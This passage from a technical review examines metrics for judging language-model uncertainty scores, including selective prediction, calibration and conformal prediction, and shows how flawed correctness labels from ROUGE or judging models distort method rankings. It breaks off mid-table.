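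A random score gets an AUPRC about equal to the share of answers in the positive class. Ou and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.705 for MaxTokProb, a score based on token probabilities, when Qwen3 1.7B reasoned through GSM8K problems. The model got about 70% of the problems right, so a random score would have had an AUPRC of about 0.70. MaxTokProb's AUROC was 0.501, so it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

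### Withholding the doubtful answers

In selective prediction, the operator cares about the quality of the answers that remain. The share of answers that a system keeps is its coverage. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines the selective risk as the average loss on the accepted inputs:

selective risk = E[loss × kept] / E[kept],

where "kept" is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a withheld one. The loss is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the share of kept answers that are wrong. The last column of the table gives this risk as coverage rises from one sixth to one.

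The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. In the example it is (0 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 2/5 + 1/2)/6, or 0.331. The accuracy–rejection curve contains the same information but plots accuracy against the share of answers rejected. The area under it (AUARC) is 1 − 0.331, or 0.669. Halving the confidences changes neither area, because the system still withholds the answers in the same order.

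Ou and colleagues list AUARC under ranking and AURC under coverage, a heading they otherwise use for formal guarantees. AURC carries no guarantee, and the "coverage" in its name is the share of answers kept. In their results, the two areas add up to almost exactly 1 on TriviaQA and GSM8K, and to about 0.994 on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For EigV on TriviaQA with Llama 3.2 3B, they report an AUARC of 0.753 and an AURC of 0.247. Their overall ranking averages seven metrics, including both of these, so it counts nearly the same result twice.

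Both areas depend heavily on the model's accuracy. A random score leaves the risk roughly equal to the model's error rate at every level of coverage, so its AURC is about that error rate. In the same experiments on TriviaQA, EigV's AUROC barely changed between Llama 3.2 1B (0.81) and the 3B version (0.84), but its AURC fell from 0.49 to 0.25. Much of that fall comes from the larger model being right more often. The AURC of P(True) also improved, from 0.69 to 0.52, although P(True) was close to chance on both models.

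The model's accuracy also limits how much a good uncertainty score can improve on a random one. With an error rate *e* and a large test set, a perfect ranking has an AURC of *e* + (1 − *e*) log(1 − *e*). For a model that is wrong half the time, a random score has an AURC of 0.50 and a perfect score has 0.15. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the values are 0.05 and 0.001. Xia and colleagues saw this effect on SciQ, where their model began with an accuracy of about 95% and most methods had a similar AUARC. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, object that any measure, however poor, gets a high AUARC if the model is accurate enough.

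The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) corrects for this by placing a score between two baselines. Goloburda and colleagues write it as

PRR = (AUC of the score − AUC of random rejection) / (AUC of perfect rejection − AUC of random rejection),

where each AUC is an area under the curve of answer quality against rejection. In the example, random rejection has an expected area of 0.5. Perfect rejection would remove the three wrong answers first, for an area of 0.808. The PRR is (0.669 − 0.5)/(0.808 − 0.5), or 0.55. Random rejection now gets 0 and perfect rejection 1 at any accuracy, which makes comparisons between models fairer. A stronger model's remaining errors may still be harder to detect, and no normalisation can remove that difference.

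Goloburda's group stops the curve at 75% rejection because nobody would run a system that rejects every answer. In the example, this removes the point at which only one answer remains, and the PRR falls from 0.55 to 0.38. PRRs from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same rejection limit.

### What one confident mistake does to the curve

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that averaging selective risk gives too much weight to mistakes made with high confidence. The most confident answer is kept at every coverage level, so an error there raises the risk at every point on the curve. The increase is largest at the lowest coverage, where that answer is the only one kept, and shrinks as it becomes one of two answers, then one of three. In a set of six answers, an error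 in the most confident one adds 0.408 to the AURC, an error in the second adds 0.242, and an error in the last adds 0.028.

Generalised risk, proposed as a replacement for selective risk, divides the number of wrong answers kept by the number of all answers, including the withheld ones. The area under the generalised risk curve (AUGRC) is the average risk that an answer is wrong but not withheld. For the six answers, the generalised risks are 0, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, and their average is 0.222. An error adds 0.167 in first place, 0.139 in second and 0.028 in last, falling by the same amount with each place.

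The next table compares the metrics on several orderings of three right answers (R) and three wrong ones (W), listed from most to least confident. It gives PRR over the whole curve and with the 75% limit.

| Order | AUROC | AURC | PRR | PRR up to 75% | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R W R R W W (the example) | 0.78 | 0.331 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.222 |
| W R R R W W | 0.67 | 0.497 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.250 |
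| R W W R R W | 0.56 | 0.428 | 0.23 | −0.05 | 0.278 |
| Random order, on average | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.292 |
| R R R W W W (perfect) | 1 | 0.192 | 1 | 1 | 0.167 |

The order W R R R W W ranks two thirds of the pairs correctly, yet its AURC is almost the same as that of a random order. R W W R R W ranks fewer pairs correctly and gets a better AURC. AURC therefore fails one of the requirements set by Traub and colleagues, that a better ranking at the same accuracy must give a better value. PRR over the whole curve has the same fault because it only rescales the area. The 75% limit removes the fault in this example by leaving out the point where the error rate depends on a single answer.

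In a large test set with accuracy *a*, AUGRC equals *a*(1 − *a*)(1 − AUROC) + ½(1 − *a*)². For answers from a single model, AUGRC and AUROC therefore always rank methods in the same order. AUGRC is useful when the choice of method also changes the answers, because it improves both when a system makes fewer mistakes and when it detects more of the ones it makes. Traub and colleagues tested 13 confidence scores for classifiers on six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the ranking of the methods on five of the datasets.

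A heavy penalty for confident errors can be appropriate. An operator who will publish only the most confident 5% of answers has good reason to care most about errors among those answers. But that operator knows the coverage in advance and can measure the selective risk at 5% directly. Traub and colleagues recommend selective risk for this purpose, for example to tell a patient how often accepted diagnoses are wrong.

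### Checking whether the confidence is a correct probability

A method can rank answers perfectly and still give misleading numbers. Calibration requires that, of all the answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80% are right. Huang and colleagues define the expected calibration error (ECE) as the average of |P(right | *C*) − *C*| over the confidences *C* that a method gives. Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so in practice researchers group them into bins:

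ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest of these gaps. With two equal-width bins divided at 0.5, the lower bin holds the answers at 0.5 and 0.3. Their average confidence is 0.4 and neither is right, so the gap is 0.4. The upper bin has an average confidence of 0.8125 and an accuracy of 0.75, a gap of 0.0625. The ECE is (2/6) × 0.4 + (4/6) × 0.0625, or 0.175, and the MCE is 0.40. Other numbers of bins give other results for the same six answers:

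| Equal-width bins | ECE | MCE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 0.175 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 0.242 | 0.425 |
| 10 | 0.392 | 0.900 |

Wide bins hide errors, because overconfidence in one answer cancels underconfidence in another in the same bin. If ten bins hold one answer each, the metric compares each probability with a single outcome of 0 or 1, so even a correct confidence of 0.8 differs from the outcome by at least 0.2. No number of bins is right for every test set, and an ECE is hard to interpret unless the number of bins is reported with it.

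The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *c* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/*n*) Σ (*cᵢ* − *yᵢ*)².

The six squared differences are 0.0025, 0.81, 0.04, 0.16, 0.25 and 0.09, and their mean, the Brier score, is 0.225. The wrong answer with confidence 0.90 accounts for 60% of it. Halving every confidence raises the Brier score to 0.236 but doesn't change AUROC or AURC.

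Halving the confidences improves the five-bin ECE from 0.242 to 0.213, because the original confidences were too high on average (0.675, when half the answers were right) and the halved ones are too low by a slightly smaller amount. The Brier score gets worse because halving brings the confidences for right and wrong answers closer together. The Brier score depends on ranking as well as calibration, which Traub and colleagues consider a drawback for anyone who only wants to know how well a method ranks.

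A score can have a low ECE without being useful. Giving all six answers a confidence of 0.5 produces an ECE of zero but doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Ou and colleagues' results for Qwen3 4B on HumanEval show a similar pattern. MaxTokProb had an ECE of 0.170, but its AUROC was exactly 0.50 and its Brier score exactly 0.25, the values that a constant confidence of 0.5 would produce. BSDetector, which combines agreement between samples with the model's judgement of its own answer, had a slightly worse ECE of 0.184 but an AUROC of 0.76.

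### Scores that are not probabilities

Calibration metrics also require scores between 0 and 1 that are meant as probabilities, but most scores in this literature are not meant that way. Huang and colleagues found semantic entropy values above 100, and the range of EigV depends on how many answers the researcher samples. Researchers must convert these scores to probabilities before computing an ECE or a Brier score.

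The five answers about Scotland in the earlier example, in classes of 3, 1 and 1, had a semantic entropy of 0.95 and an EigV of 3. Dividing the entropy by its maximum for five samples and subtracting from 1 gives a confidence of 0.41, while exp(−0.95) gives 0.39. For EigV, which ranges from 1 to 5 here, linear rescaling gives a confidence of 0.50 and the reciprocal gives 0.33. There is no particular reason to treat any of these values as the probability that the answer is right. Both conversions of a score rank the questions in the same order, so the method's AUROC is the same under either, but its ECE depends on the conversion as well as the method.

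A fairer test would fit the conversion from score to probability on separate labelled questions, for example by logistic regression, and do so for every method. This can make a poorly scaled score well calibrated if it already ranks well, but it can't fix a bad ranking.

The metrics also constrain one another, which helps reveal such problems. ECE can't exceed the MCE for the same bins or the square root of the Brier score for the same confidences. For EigV on GSM8K with Llama 3.2 1B, Ou and colleagues report an ECE of 0.38 and a Brier score of 0.07, whose square root is 0.26. Either they used different conversions for the two metrics or one of the values is wrong.

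Huang and colleagues propose rank-calibration to avoid the conversion. It requires only that reg(*u*), the average correctness of answers with uncertainty *u*, fall as *u* rises. An answer among the 10% with the lowest uncertainty should also be among the 10% with the highest expected correctness. The rank-calibration error measures how far the ranking by uncertainty differs, on average, from the ranking by expected correctness.

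This works for scores on any scale and accepts graded correctness as well as right-or-wrong labels. Graded correctness matters because researchers often use an arbitrary threshold to turn a word-overlap score into a right-or-wrong label, and Huang and colleagues found that the threshold could change which method had the best AUROC.

Estimating reg from data still requires grouping the answers, and the error depends on the grouping. If we divide the six answers into three pairs by confidence, the pairs' accuracies are 0.5, 1 and 0. The first two are in the wrong order, and the error is 0.22. With two groups of three, the accuracies are 0.67 and 0.33, and the error is zero. Rank-calibration also ignores how strongly correctness depends on uncertainty. If accuracy fell steadily from 51% for the most certain answers to 49% for the least certain, the score would have no rank-calibration error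 but would be almost useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

Some researchers report several kinds of metric together. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), which trains models to state their uncertainty, uses ECE for calibration and AUROC for ranking. It also reports the Spearman rank correlation between the stated uncertainties and the calibrated targets for the same questions. This correlation measures how well the model reproduces the targets, so it is informative about mistakes only if the targets themselves are informative about mistakes.

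### Sets that contain a right answer as often as promised

A system can return a set of candidate answers instead of rating one answer, with a guarantee that the set will contain a right one in, say, 90% of cases. Conformal prediction produces such sets from almost any score. Suppose each question has one right answer and the score is the model's confidence in each candidate.

1. Collect *n* questions with known answers that played no part in building the score. These are the calibration questions.
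2. For each one, record the confidence that the model gives to the right answer, even if it prefers another.
3. Choose the permitted failure rate α, such as 0.1 for a 90% promise.
4. Sort the recorded confidences from highest to lowest and take the one in position *k*, which is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. This is the threshold.
5. For a new question, return every candidate whose confidence is at least the threshold.

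Suppose the six example questions are the calibration set. The model gave the right answers 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 on the three questions it got right. Suppose it gave the right answers 0.35, 0.25 and 0.08 on the other three. For a promise of 70%, *k* is 7 × 0.7 = 4.9, rounded up to 5, so the threshold is the fifth-highest of these confidences, 0.25. If the model then gives Edinburgh 0.6 and Glasgow and Stirling 0.2 each, the set contains only Edinburgh. For a promise of 80%, *k* is 6 and the threshold drops to 0.08, so the set contains all three cities. This lower threshold comes from the question on which the model gave a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.90.

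For a 90% guarantee, *k* would be 7, but there are only six calibration questions, so the system would have to return every possible answer. It can rule out answers at the 90% level only if it has at least nine calibration questions.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Questions drawn independently from the same source are exchangeable. Under this assumption, the confidence in the new question's right answer is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the sorted list. The set includes the right answer whenever that confidence is in the first *k* places, which has a probability of at least *k*/(*n* + 1), and this is at least 1 − α.

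The guarantee holds even if the confidences are uncalibrated or uninformative. Halving every confidence halves the threshold and leaves the sets unchanged. Random scores would also satisfy the guarantee, but the sets would be large. Researchers should therefore report the average set size along with how often the sets contain a right answer.

The conformal guarantee is an average over questions and possible calibration sets, so a system can meet a 90% target overall while reaching 97% on geography and 60% on medicine. It also assumes exchangeability, which fails if users start asking about subjects that were rare in the calibration set or if facts change after calibration.

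With open-ended text, the system can return only candidates it has generated. If the right answer is missing from the samples for more than a share α of the calibration questions, the threshold falls to zero and the guarantee again holds only if the system returns every possible text. A developer then has to draw more samples, accept a weaker guarantee or let the system decline to answer.

Ou and colleagues describe conformal prediction in their survey and include ConU, a method that uses it, in their experiments. However, none of their seven metrics measures how often a prediction set contains a correct answer, so their results don't test ConU's guarantee.

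### How precise the estimates are

With six answers, swapping the outcomes of the two top-ranked ones changes AUROC by 0.11 and AURC by 0.17. Real test sets are larger, but the intervals around their scores can still be wide. For answers without reasoning, Ou and colleagues report margins of error of 0.04 to 0.05 on most AUROCs for HumanEval, and of less than 0.01 for TriviaQA, which has far more questions. Many of the differences between methods on HumanEval are smaller than these margins.

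Even a large test set can still give an imprecise AUROC if nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because AUROC compares the two groups. By a common approximation, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.03 with 100 right and 100 wrong answers, but about 0.09 with 10 right and 190 wrong. When Qwen3 1.7B answered GSM8K problems without reasoning, it got about 2% right, and the AUROC of the sequence-probability score had a margin of error of 0.05. With reasoning, it got about 70% right, and the margin was 0.017.

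Chance also inflates calibration errors. If a perfectly calibrated method gives 20 answers in a bin a confidence of 0.8, their observed accuracy will differ from 0.8 by about 0.07 on average, and ECE counts that difference as error in either direction. Chance affects MCE more because MCE is the error of the worst bin, which often has few answers. For SelfCheckGPT, another method based on agreement, Ou and colleagues report an MCE of 0.81 with a margin of 0.24 on HumanEval with Qwen3 1.7B.

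When two methods score the same answers, a developer can compare them more precisely by repeatedly resampling the questions and computing the difference between the methods' results each time. Using the difference accounts for hard samples of questions, which lower both results together.

### Matching the metric to the decision

The choice of metric depends on what the operator will do with the number.

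| Decision | Suitable metric | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the score that best ranks one model's errors | AUROC | An interval and the number of wrong answers |
| Find rare errors for a person to review | AUPRC, counting the errors | The error rate |
| Withhold a known share of answers | Selective risk at that coverage | An interval |
| Withhold a share that isn't yet fixed | AUGRC | The model's accuracy |
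| Compare selective prediction across models | PRR | The rejection limit and each model's accuracy |
| Weigh the cost of a mistake against the cost of a check | Brier score and ECE | The conversion and the bins |
| Offer the user several candidates | How often the set contains a right answer | The average size of the sets and the source of the calibration questions |

An operator needs calibrated confidences to set the threshold from costs, but not to set it by testing on labelled answers. Suppose a wrong answer costs four times as much as a human check. The operator should release an answer if four times its chance of being wrong is less than one, which means a confidence above 0.75. In the six-answer example, the system releases the answers at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 and sends the other three for checking. Halving every confidence leaves AUROC, AURC and PRR unchanged, but no answer then reaches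 0.75, so all six go to a person. A threshold chosen by testing on labelled answers would release the same three in both cases, because that choice uses only the ranking.

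## How errors in the correctness labels distort the results

These metrics use right-or-wrong labels from a correctness function, which usually compares each answer with a reference answer from the dataset. A published AUROC therefore measures how well a score separates answers labelled right from answers labelled wrong, whether or not the labels are correct.

Researchers rarely ask people to assign the correctness labels. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) examined 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation, published since 2020. Software labelled the answers in 61 of them, and only 14 of those 61 checked the software against human judgement.

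### From similarity to a label

Most correctness functions compute a similarity between the answer and the reference, then apply a threshold. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists the functions and thresholds in common use.

| Type | Example | What it compares | Thresholds used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | ROUGE-L F1 | Words that both texts contain in the same order | 0.1 to 1.0 |
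| Word overlap | SQuAD F1 | Shared words in any order | 0.3 |
| Embedding similarity | SentenceBERT | Vectors that represent the two texts | 0.9 |
| Trained comparison model | AlignScore | Whether the texts agree in content | 0.5 |
| Judging model | A prompted language model | Whether the two answers mean the same | None, since it replies yes or no |

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. Precision *P* is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall *R* is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The last two examples below come from *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors that used a threshold of 0.3.

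| Reference | Model's answer | ROUGE-L F1 | Label at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh | Edinburgh | 1 | Right |
| Edinburgh | The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh | 0.29 | Wrong |
| Relief (on a topographic map) | Elevation | 0 | Wrong |
| 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 0.50 | Right |

When the reference is a single word and the answer contains it, F1 is 2/(*n* + 1) for an answer of *n* words. A threshold on F1 therefore marks correct answers as wrong if they are too long. The limit is three words at a threshold of 0.5, five at 0.3, and nineteen at 0.1.

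ROUGE-L recall avoids this problem because it ignores how long the answer is. "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" has a recall of 1, but so does "Glasgow, Stirling or Edinburgh".

Some correctness functions can give a score of zero to an answer that matches the reference exactly. ROUGE-2 compares pairs of adjacent words, and BLEU compares sequences of up to four words. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used implementations return zero if either text has fewer than two words for ROUGE-2, or fewer than four for BLEU. The answer "Edinburgh" therefore scores zero against the reference "Edinburgh". Most references in the datasets the paper examined have only one or two words.

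### Random errors and shared errors

The damage depends on whether the labelling errors are related to the uncertainty score. Let *a* be the share of answers labelled right that are really wrong, and *b* the share of answers labelled wrong that are really right. AUROC compares an answer labelled right with one labelled wrong. If both labels are correct, the comparison comes out as it should. If both are mistaken, it is reversed. If only one is mistaken, the two answers are really both right or both wrong, and a score unrelated to the labelling errors orders them either way with equal probability. Adding up these cases, as Santilli and colleagues do, gives a formula that simplifies to

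measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − *a* − *b*).

With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.71, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 has a measured AUROC of 0.64. Both values move towards 0.5 but stay in the same order, as they will whenever *a* + *b* is below 1. The gap between the methods shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07, so a researcher needs more questions to detect it.

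Ielanskyi and colleagues derive a formula for labels that flip at random with probability *p*. The measured AUROC equals the true AUROC times (1 − 2*p*), plus *p*, so with 10% of labels flipped, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. The formula assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If the model is right 90% of the time, the same flip rate means that half of the answers labelled wrong are actually right, and the measured AUROC falls to 0.65. Random errors can therefore distort comparisons between models of different accuracy, even though they don't favour any method on a single model.

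Label errors that share a cause with the score can change how the methods rank. In a constructed example, the correctness function marks every answer longer than ten words as wrong and makes no other mistakes. The sampling score ranks every right answer ahead of every wrong one.

| Words in the answer | Truth | Label | Uncertainty from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Right | Right | 0.2 |
| 3 | Wrong | Wrong | 0.7 |
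| 4 | Right | Right | 0.4 |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | 0.6 |
| 11 | Wrong | Wrong | 0.8 |
| 12 | Right | Wrong | 0.1 |
| 13 | Wrong | Wrong | 0.9 |
| 14 | Right | Wrong | 0.3 |

Now suppose a rival method simply counts words and treats longer answers as more uncertain.

| Labels | AUROC of the sampling score | AUROC of the word count |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1 | 0.50 |
| Long answers labelled wrong | 0.75 | 0.92 |
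| Two right answers chosen at random and labelled wrong, on average | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The last two rows contain the same number of labelling errors. When the errors fall on long answers, a word count with no real information beats a perfect score. When they fall at random, the perfect score still leads, but by less.

Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words, like length, may be a shared cause, because unusual vocabulary can raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce the overlap with the reference. A probe can also acquire a shared bias in training. If it is trained on ROUGE labels, it may learn to recognise long answers, which will raise its score on a test that also uses ROUGE labels.

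### Length in the published tests

Many uncertainty scores depend on answer length, including sequence probability and the versions of semantic entropy that use sequence probability. Santilli and colleagues tested how this affects published results by evaluating eight methods under seven correctness functions, using four question-answering datasets and four models with about 7 billion parameters. Changing only the correctness function changed both the AUROCs and the ranking of the methods. The results for sequence probability, perplexity and the probes changed most. Plain counts of tokens or characters were competitive with actual uncertainty methods under word-overlap and embedding labels, but ranked last under AlignScore and the judging model.

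They then collected labels from four human annotators for each of 450 Qwen2.5-7B answers. They measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The prompted judge and AlignScore agreed best with the annotators, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1. Most of the word-overlap and embedding functions from earlier papers agreed poorly. Some agreed no better than chance because their thresholds gave nearly every answer the same label.

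The prompt asked for a brief but complete sentence, while the references are often a word or two, and this mismatch lowers the ROUGE-L F1 of correct answers. Length would matter less with prompts that produce one-word answers. Results in *The Illusion of Progress* support this. Without worked examples in the prompt, 7.8% of Mistral 7B's answers to NQ-Open questions were correct according to ROUGE-L, and 39.0% were correct as judged by GPT-4o mini. With five worked examples, all with short answers, the gap narrowed to 20.9% against 35.8%.

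The next table gives AUROCs from the same paper, averaged over three datasets, without worked examples. EigenScore is the agreement score, described earlier, that uses hidden states.

| Method | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L | Llama 3.1 8B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| EigenScore | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
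| Perplexity | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Answer length ranked first for both models when ROUGE-L supplied the correctness labels, but semantic entropy ranked first for both when the judge supplied them. For Llama, semantic entropy's score also changed less than any other method's. The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 45.9%, overstates the change because the paper divided the difference by the lower score. Perplexity's score fell from 0.852 to 0.584 on one dataset, which is a drop of 31% from the original score.

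Length still had some value under the judge's labels, since 0.64 is above chance and wrong answers tended to be longer. Ielanskyi and colleagues found answer length among the three best methods in 31% of their question-answering tests when several judges supplied the labels, but it came last in the study by Santilli's group. The single-sentence prompt in that study may have reduced the meaningful variation in length, though neither paper tests this.

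### How far the rankings move

Ielanskyi and colleagues compared the rankings that different correctness functions produce. On CoQA and SQuAD, the rankings split mainly between judging models and word-overlap functions. AlignScore formed a group of its own, although Santilli and colleagues found that it agreed well with people. Ielanskyi and colleagues used the smaller version of AlignScore with default settings, and they suspect that adjusting it might bring it closer to the others.

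They also measured how much a researcher could gain by choosing the function most favourable to a particular method. The table shows how often each method ranked in the top three, first with labels from several judges and then with the function most favourable to it.

| Method | Several judges | Most favourable function |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |
| Sequence probability under greedy decoding | 38% | 69% |
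| Answer length | 31% | 56% |
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Predictive entropy | 0% | 19% |

Picking the best of many options raises almost any result, so the second column is an upper limit on what selection can achieve. It isn't evidence that researchers have selected functions this way, but a researcher who reuses a function from an earlier paper may get some of the same advantage by accident.

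Ilia and Aziz compared such rankings with ones based on human labels. Four models answered 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, half of them ambiguous. Ilia and Aziz ranked seven uncertainty scores by AUROC, first under the human labels and then under many automatic correctness functions. They grouped the functions by their F1 score in predicting the human labels. The averages below cover all twelve combinations of model and question set, except those for medium-quality functions, which cover eleven because one combination had no such function.

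| Quality of the correctness function | Average rank of the truly best score | Average rank of the truly worst score |
|---|---|---|
| Good (F1 above 0.7) | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| Medium (0.3 to 0.7) | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Bad (below 0.3) | 4.4 | 4.1 |

Some movement towards the middle is inevitable, because the best score can only fall and the worst can only rise. If bad labels contained no information, both would average fourth place. The best score averaged slightly below fourth, and in some combinations far below. When Llama 8B answered ambiguous questions, P(True) was truly the best score but had an average rank of 6.4 under bad functions. This suggests that the errors were related to the scores. The best score kept an average rank better than fourth under bad functions in only three combinations, and in all three it was a sequence probability, with or without length normalisation.

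A function's quality also depended on its threshold. For Llama 8B on TriviaQA, ROUGE-L was good at 0.1 and medium at 0.3, while exact matching was bad. The human rankings are uncertain too, because each is based on 100 questions and one annotator labelled most of the answers. Where two scores have nearly equal AUROCs, a different set of 100 questions could reverse their order.

### Mistakes that a judging model shares

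Santilli and colleagues recommend using language models as judges where possible, and the evidence supports preferring them to ROUGE-L F1 for short factual questions. But it doesn't show that their labels are accurate enough for every comparison. In the human study in *The Illusion of Progress*, agreement with people was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. The researchers say they chose the 200 answers because the two methods disagreed on them, which would exaggerate ROUGE-L's faults. The published figures don't quite fit that account, because both methods have a recall of 0.957, and the two recalls would add up to 1 if the methods had disagreed on every answer. The judge's precision was only 0.74, so about a quarter of its positive labels on this set were wrong.

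A judge's labels also depend on its prompt. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the same model could give noticeably different labels under two prompts, and that changing its sampling temperature had less effect.

A more serious problem is that the judge may make the same mistakes as the model. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 of them correctly. Its confidence is 0.9 for all the correct answers and for 10 wrong ones that repeat a common misconception, and 0.3 for the other 30. Its true AUROC is 0.875, because the ten confident errors tie with the correct answers. If the judge accepts those ten errors because it reproduces the same misconception, it still labels 90% of the answers correctly, but the measured AUROC rises to 1. If it instead accepts ten wrong answers at random, the measured AUROC would average 0.82. The judge's accuracy is 90% in both cases, so accuracy alone doesn't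 show whether its errors raise or lower the measured AUROC.

In most tests the judge's input includes the reference answer, so the judge doesn't have to supply the fact itself. This should make shared misconceptions less harmful than in the example, though it doesn't rule them out. A shared preference for a certain style could have a similar effect. Santilli and colleagues warn against using one model both as the judge and as part of the uncertainty method. P(True) is the clearest case, since the model answers nearly the same question as the judge.

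The paper's human check can't show whether the judge is more lenient toward answers from its own model family. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, and all the annotated answers came from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in that family. The judge agreed well with people on those answers, which is reassuring, but the check included no answers from an unrelated model for comparison.

### Averaging over several judges

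Ielanskyi and colleagues propose using several judging models with different prompts. They compute an AUROC from each judge's labels and average the results, rather than merging the labels and computing one AUROC. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the result was as high as 0.04, or about ±0.08 at 95% confidence, which is as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. The judging for all their experiments cost around $40, because each verdict takes only a few tokens.

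The halving was estimated by drawing judges at random, with replacement, from a fixed pool of results, and averaging four such draws always halves the standard deviation. The calculation shows how much the choice of judge matters within that pool, but it doesn't reveal mistakes that every judge in the pool makes. Adding judges from the same family may therefore give a more stable AUROC that is still wrong.

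Disagreement between judges can also reveal bad questions. Ielanskyi's group inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most, and found obvious faults in most of the reference answers. One question asks which Canadian-born actor played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*. The actor is Donald Sutherland, but the accepted answers include several names for the Scottish county of Sutherland as well as his surname. Another asks what kodkods, margays and caracals are, and its only accepted answer is "(Wild) at", apparently a damaged "wild cat". A third asks who became Canada's prime minister "in November last year", without giving the year. Human annotators don't necessarily fix such errors. Santilli's group, for example, told theirs to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge.

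### Exact answers and human samples

For some tasks, a program can check the result, so no judge is needed. Ielanskyi and colleagues used BigCodeBench, where unit tests run the model's Python code, and COLLIE, where the model must write text that meets stated constraints. Such checks give the same label every time and don't depend on wording, although unit tests can still miss a bug.

Results on COLLIE also showed that judges can do badly outside trivia. A valid text there may share nothing with the reference except that both meet the constraints. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, produced rankings of the methods that correlated with those from the exact checks. A judge's agreement with people on TriviaQA is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a different kind of task.

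The choice of task also changes the ranking. To summarise results across tasks, Ielanskyi and colleagues used the Elo rating from chess. They compared methods in pairs on each dataset and model, and the method with the higher AUROC won. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. They also included tests that need no correctness labels, such as detecting unanswerable questions or scrambled passages. No method was best in every setting. Length normalisation hurt performance in nearly every setting except the scrambled passages, and simple methods were often competitive with complicated ones, especially outside question answering. An Elo rating counts a narrow win the same as a wide one and depends on which tasks the researcher includes, so it doesn't replace the separate results.

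For tasks without exact checks, Ilia and Aziz recommend validating the judge within the uncertainty test. A researcher can label a sample by hand, compute each method's AUROC with the human and the automatic labels, and see whether the order of the methods changes. The formula for random errors suggests also checking that, among answers people call right, the judge rejects uncertain ones no more often than confident ones, and making the same comparison among answers people call wrong. This takes a fairly large sample, because a judge that is wrong on 5% of 450 answers makes only about 22 errors, too few to reveal a weak relationship between errors and uncertainty. People also disagree about which answers are right. Ilia and Aziz's two annotators had a kappa of 0.88 on TriviaQA but 0.75 on ambiguous questions.

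An easier precaution is to include baselines that shouldn't work, such as answer length. If answer length ranks near the top, the researcher has reason to check whether the labels penalise long answers. Such baselines can also expose faults in the dataset. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) report in *PARALLAX* that a simple measure of text similarity, with no access to the model's internal workings, detected hallucinations almost perfectly on widely used benchmarks. They attribute this to the way the benchmarks were built. When they controlled for it, across 22 methods and 12 models, most established detectors performed near chance. The consistent exceptions were two probes trained on hidden states, one of which the paper introduced.

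## Tests that vary the source of uncertainty on purpose

Even with perfect labels, an ordinary question-answering benchmark makes uncertainty scores look better than they are. Nearly all its questions have one right answer, so when samples disagree, some of them are almost always wrong. Real users also ask questions that have several right answers or leave out information the model needs. Since 2024, researchers have built datasets that include such questions to test whether the scores still work.

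### Asking for the whole list

*MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) contains 2,042 questions that each have more than one right answer, and the model has to list every answer. Of these questions, 642 ask for facts, such as the judges in the first season of a talent show, and 400 are mathematical. The other 1,000 each present a batch of yes-or-no questions and ask which have the answer yes. The table gives average AUROCs on these questions and on existing datasets of similar questions with one answer.

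| Score | Facts: one answer | Facts: several | Mathematics: one | Mathematics: several | Yes-or-no: one | Yes-or-no: several |
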